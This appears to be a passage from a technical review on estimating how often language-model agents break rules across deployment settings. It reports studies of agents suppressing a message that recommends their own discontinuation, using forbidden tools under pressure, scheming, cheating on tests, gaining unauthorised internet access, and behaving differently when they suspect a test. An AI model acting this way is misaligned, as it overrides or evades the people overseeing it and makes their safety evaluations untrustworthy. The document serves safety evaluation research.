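Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, use text similarity in a more promising way, to compare models that have answered different questions. For each pair of models, they average the similarity of the answers, giving more weight to pairs of answers whose questions are alike. They use these averages to place every model on a map, and a regression predicts a new model's score from its position.

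On one collection of 16 tasks and 45 models, this method had an average error of 7.0 points with one question per task, while the plain average had an error of 8.1 points even with eight. On a second collection of 18 tasks and 93 models, the method's error with one question per task was 13.7 points, compared with 29.2 for the plain average. With eight questions, however, the plain average had the lower error, 9.2 points compared with 10.9. As with the Poisson process, borrowing information helps most when data are scarce.

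Scores on whole benchmarks also predict each other. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted a new model's remaining benchmark scores from five known ones, with a median error of 4.8 points across 27 models. That is accurate enough to give a rough picture of what a model can do, but not to estimate low violation rates.

### Finding and forecasting rare failures

ProEval can also search for failures by selecting the most uncertain question among those whose predicted score is above a threshold. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised the share of failures among the selected questions from 17% to 48% on StrategyQA and from 7% to 30% on GSM8K.

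Another version uses a second language model to write new questions that resemble predicted failures. These results are harder to interpret because that model also supplies the answers treated as correct. Four of the researchers solved 80 of the generated questions and found that 90% of the model's answers were right. One of the published failures is a maths problem that requires splitting 85 jelly beans equally between two bowls. Since 85 is odd, the question itself may be faulty.

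A single answer per prompt can easily miss a failure that happens only occasionally. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore gives each prompt its own failure probability over repeated answers, which is the violation function with a prompt as the setting. It proposes using a few answers per prompt to learn which kinds of prompt tend to fail, then collecting more answers to similar prompts that have not yet failed. This helps only if failure probabilities follow some pattern across prompts.

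Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid that assumption. They estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemistry, and study only the largest of these probabilities. This maximum rises predictably with the number of queries, so they can extrapolate it to as many as a thousand times more queries than they tested. The method doesn't require a measure of distance between queries, but it forecasts the highest probability without identifying which query will produce it.

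### From single answers to long runs

Other models' records would be much less informative about a well-behaved agent. Suppose 15 earlier email assistants each did one run in the same setting, and each had a 1% chance of leaking data. All 15 runs would be clean with probability 86%, and the score-based kernel would then have zero variance in that setting. Benchmarks don't have this problem because models often fail their questions. An evaluator could replace single outcomes with estimated rates, but that would take hundreds of runs per setting for every earlier assistant. If the new setting is one customer's private inbox, no other assistant has worked in it.

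A long run leaves a detailed record, or trace, of what the agent did. In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, Johnson and Helm (2026) use these traces to predict an agent's full benchmark score from a few tasks. Embeddings of the raw traces described ability poorly because they mostly reflected which model and surrounding software had produced the traces. Johnson and Helm therefore had a language model write a structured summary of each trace and embedded the summaries instead, which kept more information about the task and whether the agent succeeded. With the full set of earlier agents for comparison, their predictions beat the baselines on both benchmarks at every number of tasks.

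The best source of earlier results may be previous versions of the same agent. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that most methods for shortening benchmarks learn from a collection of different language models, whereas a company often tests one agent repeatedly as it changes. Last month's version of the email assistant is probably more similar to this month's than a competitor's product is. But if the update changed how the assistant handles messages from strangers, the old runs could mislead the evaluator in the settings she most needs to test.

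## Experiments that vary the settings of language-model agents

Nobody appears to have fitted a Gaussian process to a language-model agent's violation rate across deployment settings and checked its predictions in settings not used to fit it. The closest work applies the same mathematics to other problems. Huang and colleagues model errors on benchmark questions, and *MALBO* (2025) uses a Gaussian process to optimise teams of language-model agents, which only requires the surrogate to be accurate near the best teams. But several groups have varied agents' settings for other purposes, and we can use their published numbers to see how regular the relationship is between the settings and the rates.

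### Pressure that rises during a run

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave agents a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one forbidden. The system prompt named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so an agent could finish the task only by using the forbidden one. Each time the agent gave up or used up its 12 turns, it received a message that raised the pressure, for example with a closer deadline or a larger financial loss. The 12 messages made 13 pressure levels, including the start. A run ended when the agent used the forbidden tool or got through all the levels without using it.

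The study combined 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure and ran the resulting 5,874 tasks three times on each of 12 models. With about 17,600 runs per model, chance hardly affects the curves. The table shows the approximate share of runs that had ended in a violation by each level. We calculated these shares from each model's final violation rate and the share of its violations that had occurred by that level.

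| Pressure level | o3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (task only) | 2.1% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 14.2% | 30.9% | 58.2% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 16.0% | 51.1% | 69.0% |
| 4 | 8.6% | 21.5% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 9.9% | 36.0% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| 12 | 10.5% | 46.1% | 77.8% | 79.0% |

GPT-4o's rate rises gradually, while both Gemini models' rates rise mostly by level 4. An evaluator who had only the rates at levels 2 and 8 could estimate the rate at level 4 by drawing a straight line between them on the log-odds scale. For GPT-4o, this gives 21.5%, which matches the measured rate. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gives 61%, which is ten points too low.

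Interpolation is less accurate near pressure level 0. A straight line between the rates at levels 0 and 2 underestimates the rate at level 1 for all four models. It gives 8% instead of 14% for GPT-4o, and 17% instead of 31% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding even a mild pressure message apparently has an effect separate from the level of pressure. An evaluator could handle this by adding a yes-or-no factor for whether there is any pressure, alongside the graded one.

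These curves also can't go down, which makes them smoother, because a run that contains a violation is counted at every later level. To see the effect of each message, we can calculate the share of runs with no earlier violation that broke the rule at each level. For GPT-4o, this share is about 11% at level 1, 2% at levels 2 and 3, 6% at level 6 and 4% at level 12. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it falls from 28% at level 1 to under 1% at level 12.

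A run reaches level 12 only if the agent has already held out 12 times, and the agent still has that history in its context, so these results don't show that strong pressure works less well than mild pressure. Fitting a surrogate requires the violation rate in fresh runs that start at level 6 or level 12, which the escalating design doesn't provide.

The numbering of the levels is also a problem for a distance-based kernel, because consecutive levels may not be equally far apart. For GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of each model's violations that occurred at level 4 was about twice the share at level 3, and the share jumped again at level 11. Because the jumps occur at the same levels for all three models, the cause is probably the messages, whose content and sender change from level to level. Levels 3 and 4 may be further apart than levels 2 and 3. An evaluator could estimate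 the spacing from earlier models and rescale the levels before testing a new one.

### Longer contexts

Results for context length are less orderly. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to use simulated tools for harmful tasks such as fraud. The researchers padded the prompts with up to 200,000 random tokens, or 800,000 for one model, and recorded how often each agent refused.

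| Agent | Refusal rate as the padding grows |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rises from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens, then is lower at 800,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast | Falls gradually from about 80%, starting at around 5,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dips slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumps near the model's limit |
| GPT-5 | Stays very high throughout |

Hadeliya and colleagues say in their abstract that Grok's decline ends at about 10%, but in their results they say it ends at half the original rate. They used 44 tasks and at least three random seeds, so some points may rest on only 132 runs. At a refusal rate of 40%, the standard error would be about four percentage points, or more if repeats of the same task tend to give similar results. The large changes in the curves are therefore real, but the small bumps may be noise.

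A refusal rate also isn't one minus a violation rate, because an agent that doesn't refuse a harmful task may still fail to complete it. Grok's score on harmless tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved, and its score on harmful ones fell to a third. Measured by completed harm, both agents became safer in long contexts because they completed less of any task, just as the grid-world agent never hit an obstacle because it stood still.

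Interpolation fails on changes like the drop in Grok's abilities. Someone who had tested it at 10,000 and 50,000 tokens would have had little reason to expect a collapse at 100,000. DeepSeek-V3.1's score on harmful tasks rose up to 50,000 tokens and then returned to about where it had started, so tests at only the shortest and longest lengths would have suggested that length made no difference.

Length also doesn't fully describe the setting. GPT-4.1-nano did better with padding from novels than with random tokens, and did worst with padding made of other tasks. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, padding placed before the task did less damage than padding placed after it. A company that tests its email assistant on long threads of newsletters may therefore learn little about how it handles long threads of requests.

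*LongSafety* (2025) reports a similar split between models, for chat models rather than agents. The study shortened the long contexts of 200 prompts, keeping the most relevant paragraphs. Safety declined steadily with context length for the Llama 3.1 models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it fell sharply between no context and the shortest context tested, then hardly changed. The largest change again came between none and a little, as it did with the first pressure message. When a factor can be absent, evaluators should test it at zero, at a low level and at a high level.

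These curves are regular enough for a Gaussian process to follow with runs at eight or ten lengths. It would have trouble with runs at only three lengths, or with a length scale taken from a different model.

### Twelve factors at once

Measuring how factors combine requires varying them together. The largest experiment that varies many factors at once comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 environments. In one environment, an assistant decides which workplace messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers counted how often models took "unsanctioned" actions, such as suppressing that message. They used GPT-5 to judge the runs, with a specific description of the forbidden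 action for each environment.

They varied 12 factors. Six are "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent that pursues goals of its own:

- whether the system prompt gives the agent a goal
- whether the people around it have a conflicting goal
- whether it faces replacement or some other threat
- whether anyone will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would actually work
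- whether its reasoning is private

The other six are instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions about independence, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant filler, the date, and the name of the tag that marks the model's reasoning.

The factors have between two and eight values each, which makes about 7.4 million possible settings per environment, too many to cover with a grid. Järviniemi and colleagues drew the value of every factor at random for each run, so nearly every run was in a new setting. They then fitted an additive logistic model with only 41 parameters besides a baseline for each language model and environment. With the normal priors they used, this is a Gaussian process with an additive kernel.

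UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that goal instructions and goal conflict had the most consistent effects. Each raised the odds of unsanctioned behaviour about 1.5 times, which would turn a rate of 5% into 7.3%, or 50% into 60%. When either had a clear effect in a particular model and environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to consult people also mattered and mostly worked as intended. The effects of threats and private reasoning were less consistent, and those of oversight even less so. Strategic and non-strategic factors each explained about half of what the statistical model could explain.

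### Effects that differ between models and environments

An effect can be consistent in direction but not in size. In one environment, a busy user asks the assistant to send an email objecting to a purchase of computer chips, and the unsanctioned action is failing to send it. The Claude 4.5 models practically never failed to send it when there was no goal conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 53% of all its runs, and about three quarters of the runs included a conflict, so its failure rate with a conflict must have been around 70%. That increase multiplies the odds of failure by far more than 1.5.

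(The behaviour itself was fairly innocent. The models often asked the user to confirm before sending.)

When Järviniemi and colleagues left out this environment and three others where the unsanctioned action was open to dispute, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. An evaluator who measured the effect of goal conflict in the chip-purchase environment and assumed the same effect for a spam filter would have been badly wrong.

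Adding filler emails or alerts unrelated to the test raised unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, lowered it in Meta's, had almost no effect in Google's, and had mixed effects in OpenAI's. A statistical model that assumes filler has the same effect on every developer's models would average these effects to nearly zero and be wrong about both Anthropic's and Meta's models.

Differences between developers matter less to a company testing one agent, since it can fit a separate surrogate to that agent. Differences between environments are harder to avoid. Järviniemi and colleagues used the label "goal conflict" for different texts in different environments, and one company's inboxes will differ from another's in ways that no short list of factors records. An evaluator most needs to know whether the factors' effects are additive within one environment, for one model.

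### Half of the predictable variation

In an appendix, Järviniemi and colleagues took a few selected pairs of model and environment and ran a random subset of the settings 29 more times each, for a total of 30 runs per setting. They used these runs to estimate the rate in each setting separately, and then to estimate how well a perfect predictor would do if it knew every setting's true rate. They compared the additive model with this predictor. Chance variation within a setting doesn't count against the additive model in this comparison, because a perfect predictor couldn't foresee it either.

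On average, the additive model captured roughly half of the predictable variation, but only when it included factors specific to each environment, such as how theatrical a security alert sounded. With only the 12 standard factors, it often captured much less. So an additive model is far better than no model, but it misses a lot of repeatable variation.

Some of the missing half may come from interactions between the factors, and some comes from variables that the additive model left out. In one environment, the agent reviewed records of other agents' work, and a random seed determined which records it saw, but neither version of the additive model included the seed. Järviniemi and colleagues attribute a particularly poor result with one model to this omission. Interactions are a bigger threat to the whole approach than an omission like this, which the evaluator can easily repair by recording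 which documents the agent received and including some description of them.

The figure of one half is also rough. One of the estimates came out above 100%, which is impossible. A simple entropy calculation from 30 runs also makes settings look more predictable than they are, because chance differences between them are counted as real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues don't describe their procedure in detail, but if they didn't correct for this, the additive model did better than half.

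The researchers tested for interactions once, checking whether the effectiveness of an unsanctioned action mattered more when the agent had a goal, when nobody was overseeing it, or when it had particular instructions for reasoning. They found no significant interactions and did not investigate further, partly because they expected interactions to be smaller than the factors' separate effects and to average out across models and environments.

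That decision is reasonable for a study of general tendencies, but it is of little help in predicting one agent's behaviour in one environment, because interactions that cancel out across 11 environments can still be large in each of them. The test also involved a factor that had little effect on its own. Detecting interactions also requires many more runs. With two equally common values per factor, estimating an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many runs. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, reaching the same statistical significance takes 16 times as many.

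### Changing a tool or its name

Sehwag and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison of two factors, the model and the name of the forbidden tool. The tool had an alarming name, such as "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access", in half of their comparisons and a bland one, such as "enable_direct_log_access_mode", in the other half. Its function and the system prompt's warning about it were the same in both cases. The bland name raised o4-mini's violation rate from 15.8% to 59.3% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 47.1%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's only from 77.8% to 78.6%.

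Some changes of wording greatly affect how an agent behaves, and a list of factors that recorded only the agent's tools would miss them. Other changes have almost no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, found that rewording a user's instructions had practically no influence on unsanctioned behaviour. Because it isn't obvious in advance which changes matter, there is reason to include a few rewordings as a factor in any test.

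Sehwag and colleagues also report the rates separately for four kinds of danger: biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-proliferation (an agent copying itself or gathering resources). We used these rates for a small test of additivity on data left out of the prediction. For each model, we calculated the average increase in log-odds when the bland name replaced the alarming one in three of the domains. We added this average to the log-odds under the alarming name in the fourth domain, and compared the result with the actual rate under the bland name there. Doing this for 12 models and four domains gave 48 predictions.

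| Prediction for the bland name in the fourth domain | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average bland-name rate in the other three domains | 9.4 points |
| Alarming-name rate plus the average increase, in log-odds | 5.0 points |
| Alarming-name rate plus the average increase, in percentage points | 4.8 points |

Assuming additivity roughly halves the error. This improvement doesn't depend on the log-odds scale, since adding percentage points works just as well.

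The log-odds predictions were off by an average of less than three percentage points for six of the 12 models, but by 13 for Claude Sonnet 4. The bland name multiplied that model's odds of a violation by about 13 in biology but only 4.5 in cybersecurity, so the additive prediction for cybersecurity was 64%, while the actual rate was 46%. Each rate is an average over hundreds of scenarios, which cancels out any interactions that differ between scenarios, so predictions for single scenarios would presumably be worse.

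Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, studied scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues goals that its operators don't share. In one case, removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to below 10%. More oversight sometimes raised the rate.

The first of these results is more dramatic but less of a problem for an additive model. Such a model can represent a factor with a huge effect, provided the evaluator knows to include it. It can't represent an effect that depends on the rest of the setting, and two rates, one with a tool and one without, aren't enough to tell whether the tool's effect varies in this way. The result about oversight, however, is evidence against additivity, because no single number can describe the effect of oversight if it lowers the rate in some settings and raises it in others.

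### Regular enough to interpolate?

An optimistic reading of these results could be that violation rates are fairly regular once the right factors are included. Goal conflict nearly always shifts the rate in the same direction, and instructions mostly work as intended. Pressure raises violations by different amounts in different models, but usually smoothly, and additive predictions halve the error in the tool-name data. On this reading, agents look erratic mainly because evaluators leave out factors that matter, such as a tool's name, the position of the padding, or whether a factor is absent or present in a small amount.

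The same experiments also support a pessimistic reading. Evaluators have to think of the right factors first, and nobody would have listed a tool's name as a factor before seeing its effect on o4-mini. Effects differ in size between environments and sometimes change sign. Even with extra factors chosen for each environment, the additive model misses about half of the predictable variation. If most of that half comes from interactions among three or four factors at a time, an evaluator would have to test nearly every combination anyway, and the surrogate would save very little testing.

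We think the optimistic reading is closer to the truth for one agent in one environment, and the pessimistic reading for predictions across environments. But the evidence within environments is limited, mainly to the entropy comparison, which can't distinguish interactions from missing factors, and a single search for interactions that was unlikely to detect any.

Järviniemi and colleagues had almost nothing to fit for many of the best-behaved models, so any regularity in their data describes agents that misbehave fairly often. Although the team had deliberately modified the environments to elicit unsanctioned actions, there were none in 74 of the 253 pairs of model and environment, and Claude Opus 4.5 took none in nine of its 11 environments.

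### A comparison on held-out settings

A fairly cheap experiment could settle much of this, and most of the data for it already exist. Järviniemi and colleagues have published their code and transcripts, but they don't report how well their model predicts settings that it wasn't fitted to. Anyone could find out by fitting three models to part of the data and scoring them on the rest:

1. A constant model, which predicts the same rate in every setting.
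2. The additive logistic model.
3. A Gaussian process whose kernel is the additive one plus a product kernel, so that combinations of factors can have effects of their own.

The comparison should use one pair of model and environment at a time, and only pairs with many violations. A good candidate is Llama 4 Scout in an environment where an email assistant can leak company information. The model took the unsanctioned action in 1,395 of 7,226 runs, or 19%.

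How the runs are split between training and test matters more than how many there are. If the evaluator holds out runs at random, every pair of factor values in the test will also occur in the training data, and the test will be too easy. The evaluator should instead hold out a whole combination, such as every run with both goal conflict and oversight, and train on runs that include those with only one of the two. A company faces the same prediction problem when it has tested a browser and file search separately and is about to switch on both. In this environment, runs with both goal conflict and oversight should make up about 19% of the total, or 1,350.

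Nearly every setting occurs only once, so there are no observed rates to compare with the predictions. The usual solution is to score each run by the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and average the scores. Suppose the true rate in the held-out combination is 30%, the additive model predicts 20%, and the Gaussian process gets it right. The Gaussian process then scores better by an average of

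0.3 ln(0.30/0.20) + 0.7 ln(0.70/0.80) = 0.028

per run. That is small compared with the run-to-run noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.25, but about 310 runs are enough to make the difference two standard errors. The 1,350 runs are therefore plenty. If the true rate were 23% instead of 30%, it would take about 3,000 runs, so a single held-out combination can reveal large interactions but not small ones. Repeating the comparison over many combinations and many pairs of model and environment would help with the small ones.

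The evaluator should also repeat the comparison with training sets of, say, 100, 300 and 1,000 runs. A Gaussian process that does no better than the additive model after 100 runs may do much better after 1,000, because twelve factors with these numbers of values have 734 possible pairwise interactions, compared with 41 separate effects. Since the method is meant to save runs, the result at 100 probably matters more than the result at 1,000.

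If the additive model predicts clearly better than the constant one and the Gaussian process adds no improvement, ordinary logistic regression is enough, at least for that budget. If the Gaussian process predicts best, the factors interact, and the interactions are regular enough to learn. If neither predicts much better than a constant, even though repeated runs show that the rates differ between settings, then either the list of factors is missing something important or the interactions are too irregular to learn. The evaluator can try to tell these apart by adding more factors and fitting again.

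The evaluator needs to check calibration separately, and can do so by sorting the held-out runs by predicted rate, dividing them into groups, and comparing the share of violations in each group with the prediction. A surrogate with a good average score is still dangerous if it predicts 5% for a group with an actual rate of 15%.

These data can't test interpolation along a graded factor such as context length. The filler factor has only two values, "minimal" and "full", and the eight dates are the nearest thing to a numerical scale. Testing context length would require new runs. Eight lengths with 300 runs each would be a reasonable start, giving a standard error of 2.3 percentage points per length at a violation rate of 20%. The evaluator could then hold out each of the six inner lengths in turn and check whether the other seven predict its violation rate. At the prices Bhardwaj reports,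 the 2,400 runs would cost between about $70 and $36,000, depending on the agent.

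## Whether an estimate made in testing holds in deployment

A surrogate can predict violation rates well in an evaluator's tests and still be wrong about them when customers use the agent. It might be overconfident about settings unlike the tested ones, or the tests might differ from real use in a way that comparing tests with each other can't reveal. Overconfidence is the easier problem because the evaluator can check for it before release using existing test runs.

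### Holding out whole settings

Suppose she has tested the email assistant at 20 thread lengths, with 40 runs at each. To check the surrogate, she hides 10 runs at every length and predicts them from the rest. A surrogate with a length scale near zero, which treats every length as unrelated to the others, would pass easily, because the 30 remaining runs at each length are enough to predict the hidden ones about as well as any model could. But at an untested length, its predictions would be no better than the prior.

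An evaluator with 40 runs at each of 20 lengths can test how well the surrogate predicts unseen settings by hiding all the runs at one length and predicting them from the other 19 lengths. She should refit everything without the hidden runs, including the kernel's length scale, and repeat this for each length. If some settings share material, she should hide them together. For example, if the 20 settings use only five inboxes, she should hide all the settings that use one inbox, then do the same for each of the others, because the next customer's inbox will be new.

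### Checking coverage with ten runs per setting

The true violation rate in a hidden setting is unknown, so a 95% interval for it is hard to check. With ℓ = 1, the surrogate's interval for 20-message threads was 7.5% to 28%. Suppose the true rate there is 15% and the evaluator makes ten runs. The observed rate would fall outside the interval 38% of the time, either below it with zero violations or above it with three or more. An evaluator who counted these results as misses could reject a good surrogate.

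She should compare the observed count with the surrogate's prediction for the count, which averages the binomial distribution over the posterior:

P(k) = ∫ Binomial(k; n, σ(f)) p(f | data) df

For ten runs on 20-message threads, this gives a probability of 21% for no violations, 32% for exactly one, and 98% for four or fewer. The result is therefore a hit if there are four or fewer violations and a miss otherwise.

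An evaluator needs many hidden settings to learn much about whether a surrogate's intervals are reliable. Even if the counts in 20 hidden settings all fall within the intervals, she can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the intervals hold only 86% of the time. Low rates are even harder to check. If the true violation rate is 0.5%, as the surrogate predicts, ten runs will all be clean about 95% of the time, and nearly any surrogate would pass. The evaluator can pool such settings. With ten runs in each of 50 settings, she would expect 2.5 violations if the predictions were right, and eight or more would be strong evidence that they are too low.

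### Conformal inference

Conformal inference uses a surrogate's errors on settings outside its training data to set a margin of error. The resulting guarantee doesn't require the Gaussian process to be right. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, apply it to simulators that output a robustness score, which is positive if a run satisfies the property, negative if it violates it, and larger the further the run is from the boundary. Their procedure has four steps:

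1. Draw m settings at random from the distribution of interest and simulate each one.
2. Split the settings into two halves and fit a surrogate to the first half.
3. Compute the size of the surrogate's error in each setting of the second half.
4. Take the k-th smallest of these errors as the margin d, where k is (m/2 + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

If a new setting comes from the same distribution as the tested ones, its score then lies within a margin d of the prediction with probability at least 1 − α. With m = 100 and α = 5%, there are 50 errors and d is the 49th smallest. The new setting's error is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when ranked with the other 50, so it falls within the margin with probability 49/51, or about 96%. The guarantee holds even if the surrogate is bad, but its large errors make the margin wider.

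Qin and colleagues use the margin to label whole regions of settings. A region is safe if the surrogate's lowest prediction minus d is above zero, and unsafe if its highest prediction plus d is below zero. Otherwise they split the region and start again with new simulations. They tried this on a car that must rock its way up a hill, a neural network that keeps a car in its lane, the flight controller of an F-16 and an artificial pancreas. The hill-climbing car took 364 regions when they split each region at the point where a Gaussian process was most uncertain, compared with 457 when they split at random. At 100 simulations per region, 364 regions took about 36,000 simulations, even though only two factors varied.

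The labels mostly matched a dense grid of simulations. For a patient who eats two meals a day, the method labelled 54.4% of the space unsafe, and the grid gave 52.5%. The exception was the F-16's ground-avoidance system, where the method labelled 96% of the space unsafe and the grid results were visibly different. Qin and colleagues point out that the true score rises and falls repeatedly there. Their kernel also describes only linear effects plus noise, so the surrogate couldn't have fit those changes.

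A poor fit should have widened the margin until the method gave no label. One reason this may not have happened is that the method keeps splitting regions until an interval excludes zero, so a region whose margin is too small by chance is more likely to get a label. Similarly, an evaluator who stops testing once an interval looks narrow invalidates the interval's guarantee.

Qin and colleagues also say that the method can potentially give the required guarantee with any number of samples, but their own formula needs at least 19 errors at the 95% level. They used ten simulations per region for the pancreas. Even if all ten had gone into the second half, the formula would require the 11th smallest of ten errors, which does not exist. When they compared the labels with a direct estimate of tail risk, the two disagreed in up to 71% of regions with five simulations each, and in under 3% with 100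 or more.

The guarantee also holds only on average over settings. If risky settings make up 5% of use, a surrogate could be wrong in all of them and still have 95% coverage, provided it is right everywhere else. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that coverage in each setting is a much stronger property and is hard to achieve without further assumptions.

A yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an agent leaks, has no robustness score, and predicting "no leak" for an agent that leaks in 1% of runs is right 99% of the time but identifies no risky settings. The evaluator can apply the procedure to observed rates instead. With 40 settings of 30 runs each, the evaluator fits the surrogate on 20 settings and measures its errors on the other 20, and the margin is the largest of those errors. But a rate observed over 30 runs is noisy, so at a violation rate of 15%, even a perfect surrogate would typically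 get a margin of about 14 percentage points.

Esposito and Picchiami certify the surrogate's average error instead of an interval in each setting in *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*. For a simulated water pump, they trained a surrogate on 1,000 simulations and used about 4,500 more to establish that its average relative error was 1.1%. They could then estimate the pump's average performance to within 2% from the surrogate alone, whereas direct simulation took about 60,600 runs. The final margin cannot be smaller than the surrogate's average error, and the method reports a failure if that error is too large.

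### A different mix of settings

Both guarantees require new settings to come from the same distribution as the test settings. Total variation distance measures a mismatch as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of settings. If this distance is 10 percentage points, a 95% conformal guarantee can fall to 85% but no lower.

The average violation rate can change more dramatically. In the earlier example, ordinary settings had a rate of 0.2% and risky ones 10%, and the overall rate was 0.69% when risky settings made up 5% of use. If their share grows to 15%, the overall rate rises to

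0.85 × 0.2% + 0.15 × 10% = 1.67%

although the assistant behaves exactly as before. A company with a good surrogate can recompute the average with the new shares, and needs new runs only if customers have moved into settings where the surrogate is uncertain.

Checking the shares is fairly easy, because it requires only the factor values of real runs, without judging whether any run violated the property. With a sample of 2,000 logged runs, the standard error on a 5% share is about half a percentage point. The check has to be repeated because the shares can change in response to how the assistant behaves. A sender who discovers that attacks work better in long threads will send them in long threads, which will shift the deployment distribution towards the settings with the highest violation rates.

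### Factors nobody recorded

If a factor has the same value in every test, the runs contain no information about its effect, and neither held-out settings nor conformal margins will reveal the problem. The evaluator may not even have listed the factor. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, but the test instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, so any table of settings would have listed these runs under "no internet".

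Finding the affected runs afterwards was also difficult. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a group of runs that also had internet access, including one with a fourth incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

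Repeated runs can expose hidden factors that vary between tests. Suppose an evaluator repeats one recorded setting in 20 batches of 30 runs, on different days and with different documents. If the violation rate is a constant 20%, the batch rates should have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A standard deviation of 15 points would mean that something she didn't record is changing the rate.

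### When the judge errs more often than the agent

False alarms do the most damage when violations are rare. Consider a judge that catches every violation and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs:

| True violation rate | Violations in 10,000 runs | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 100 | 1.2% |

At a true rate of 0.1%, ten of every eleven of the judge's flags are false. An update that doubled the number of violations would raise the observed rate by only 0.1 percentage points. To detect that change at two standard errors, an evaluator would need about 93,000 runs of each version, compared with 12,000 if the judge made no mistakes.

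An error rate of 1% is realistic. In the propensity study, Järviniemi and colleagues had GPT-5 read transcripts for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. GPT-5 flagged 10 of 770 transcripts (1.3%) from models made by companies other than Anthropic. The researchers read those 10 and found that every flag was false or ambiguous.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the observed rate works only if the evaluator knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If a person checks 1,000 clean runs and finds ten false alarms, the estimate of 1% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, three times the violation rate the evaluator wants to measure. Having people read every flagged run is much better. Ten thousand runs produce about 110 flags, which take a few days to read.

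Missed violations are harder to fix. If someone reads 1,000 unflagged runs and finds no violations, up to 0.3% of unflagged runs could still contain one, so the judge might be missing most violations. AISI, the UK institute behind the propensity study, faced this problem when it counted models' attempts to cheat in its tests. It revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, estimated the monitor's miss rate using examples of cheating that people had found, and presented its counts as lower bounds.

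A surrogate makes judge errors harder to notice when those errors depend on the setting. If a judge mistakes quoted text for newly sent text, it will raise more false alarms in longer threads. The surrogate would then learn a smooth, reproducible rise in flagged leaks with thread length and predict that rise correctly in held-out settings, even though the assistant leaks no more often in long threads than in short ones.

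### Model updates

The runs measure the version of the agent that produced them. One way to reuse them after an update is to treat the version as another categorical factor, with a correlation ρ between the old and new latent functions. With ρ = 0.9 and the earlier prior, knowing that the old version's rate in some setting was exactly 5% gives an interval from 2.4% to 12% for the new version's rate there, which more runs of the old version can't narrow.

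Choosing ρ is guesswork, and an update can change a factor's effect as well as the overall rate. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how often two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable took a forbidden shortcut in a test environment built to tempt them. One variant of the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

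| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Suppose an evaluator had measured both prompts on Fable 5.1 but only the original prompt on Fable 5.2. If she had assumed that the line had the same effect on the log-odds as on Fable 5.1, she would have predicted a rate of 30% with the line on Fable 5.2. The actual rate was 7%. The gap is large, but the results come from one environment after a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

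Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. After an update, an evaluator should therefore rerun tests in a range of settings that includes the important combinations of factors, because rerunning only the baseline would have missed the change in Fable.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, its suspicion is a factor in the setting, and the value of that factor in every test may differ from its value in every real use.

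Let a(x) be the share of test runs in setting x in which the agent believes it is being tested, v₁(x) its violation rate when it believes this, and v₀(x) its rate when it doesn't. The tests then measure

v_test(x) = a(x)·v₁(x) + (1 − a(x))·v₀(x)

while deployment, where we can suppose suspicion is rare, produces a rate close to v₀(x). With a = 96%, v₁ = 1% and v₀ = 10%, the tests would show 1.4% and the customers would experience 10%. More test runs would only make the 1.4% more precise.

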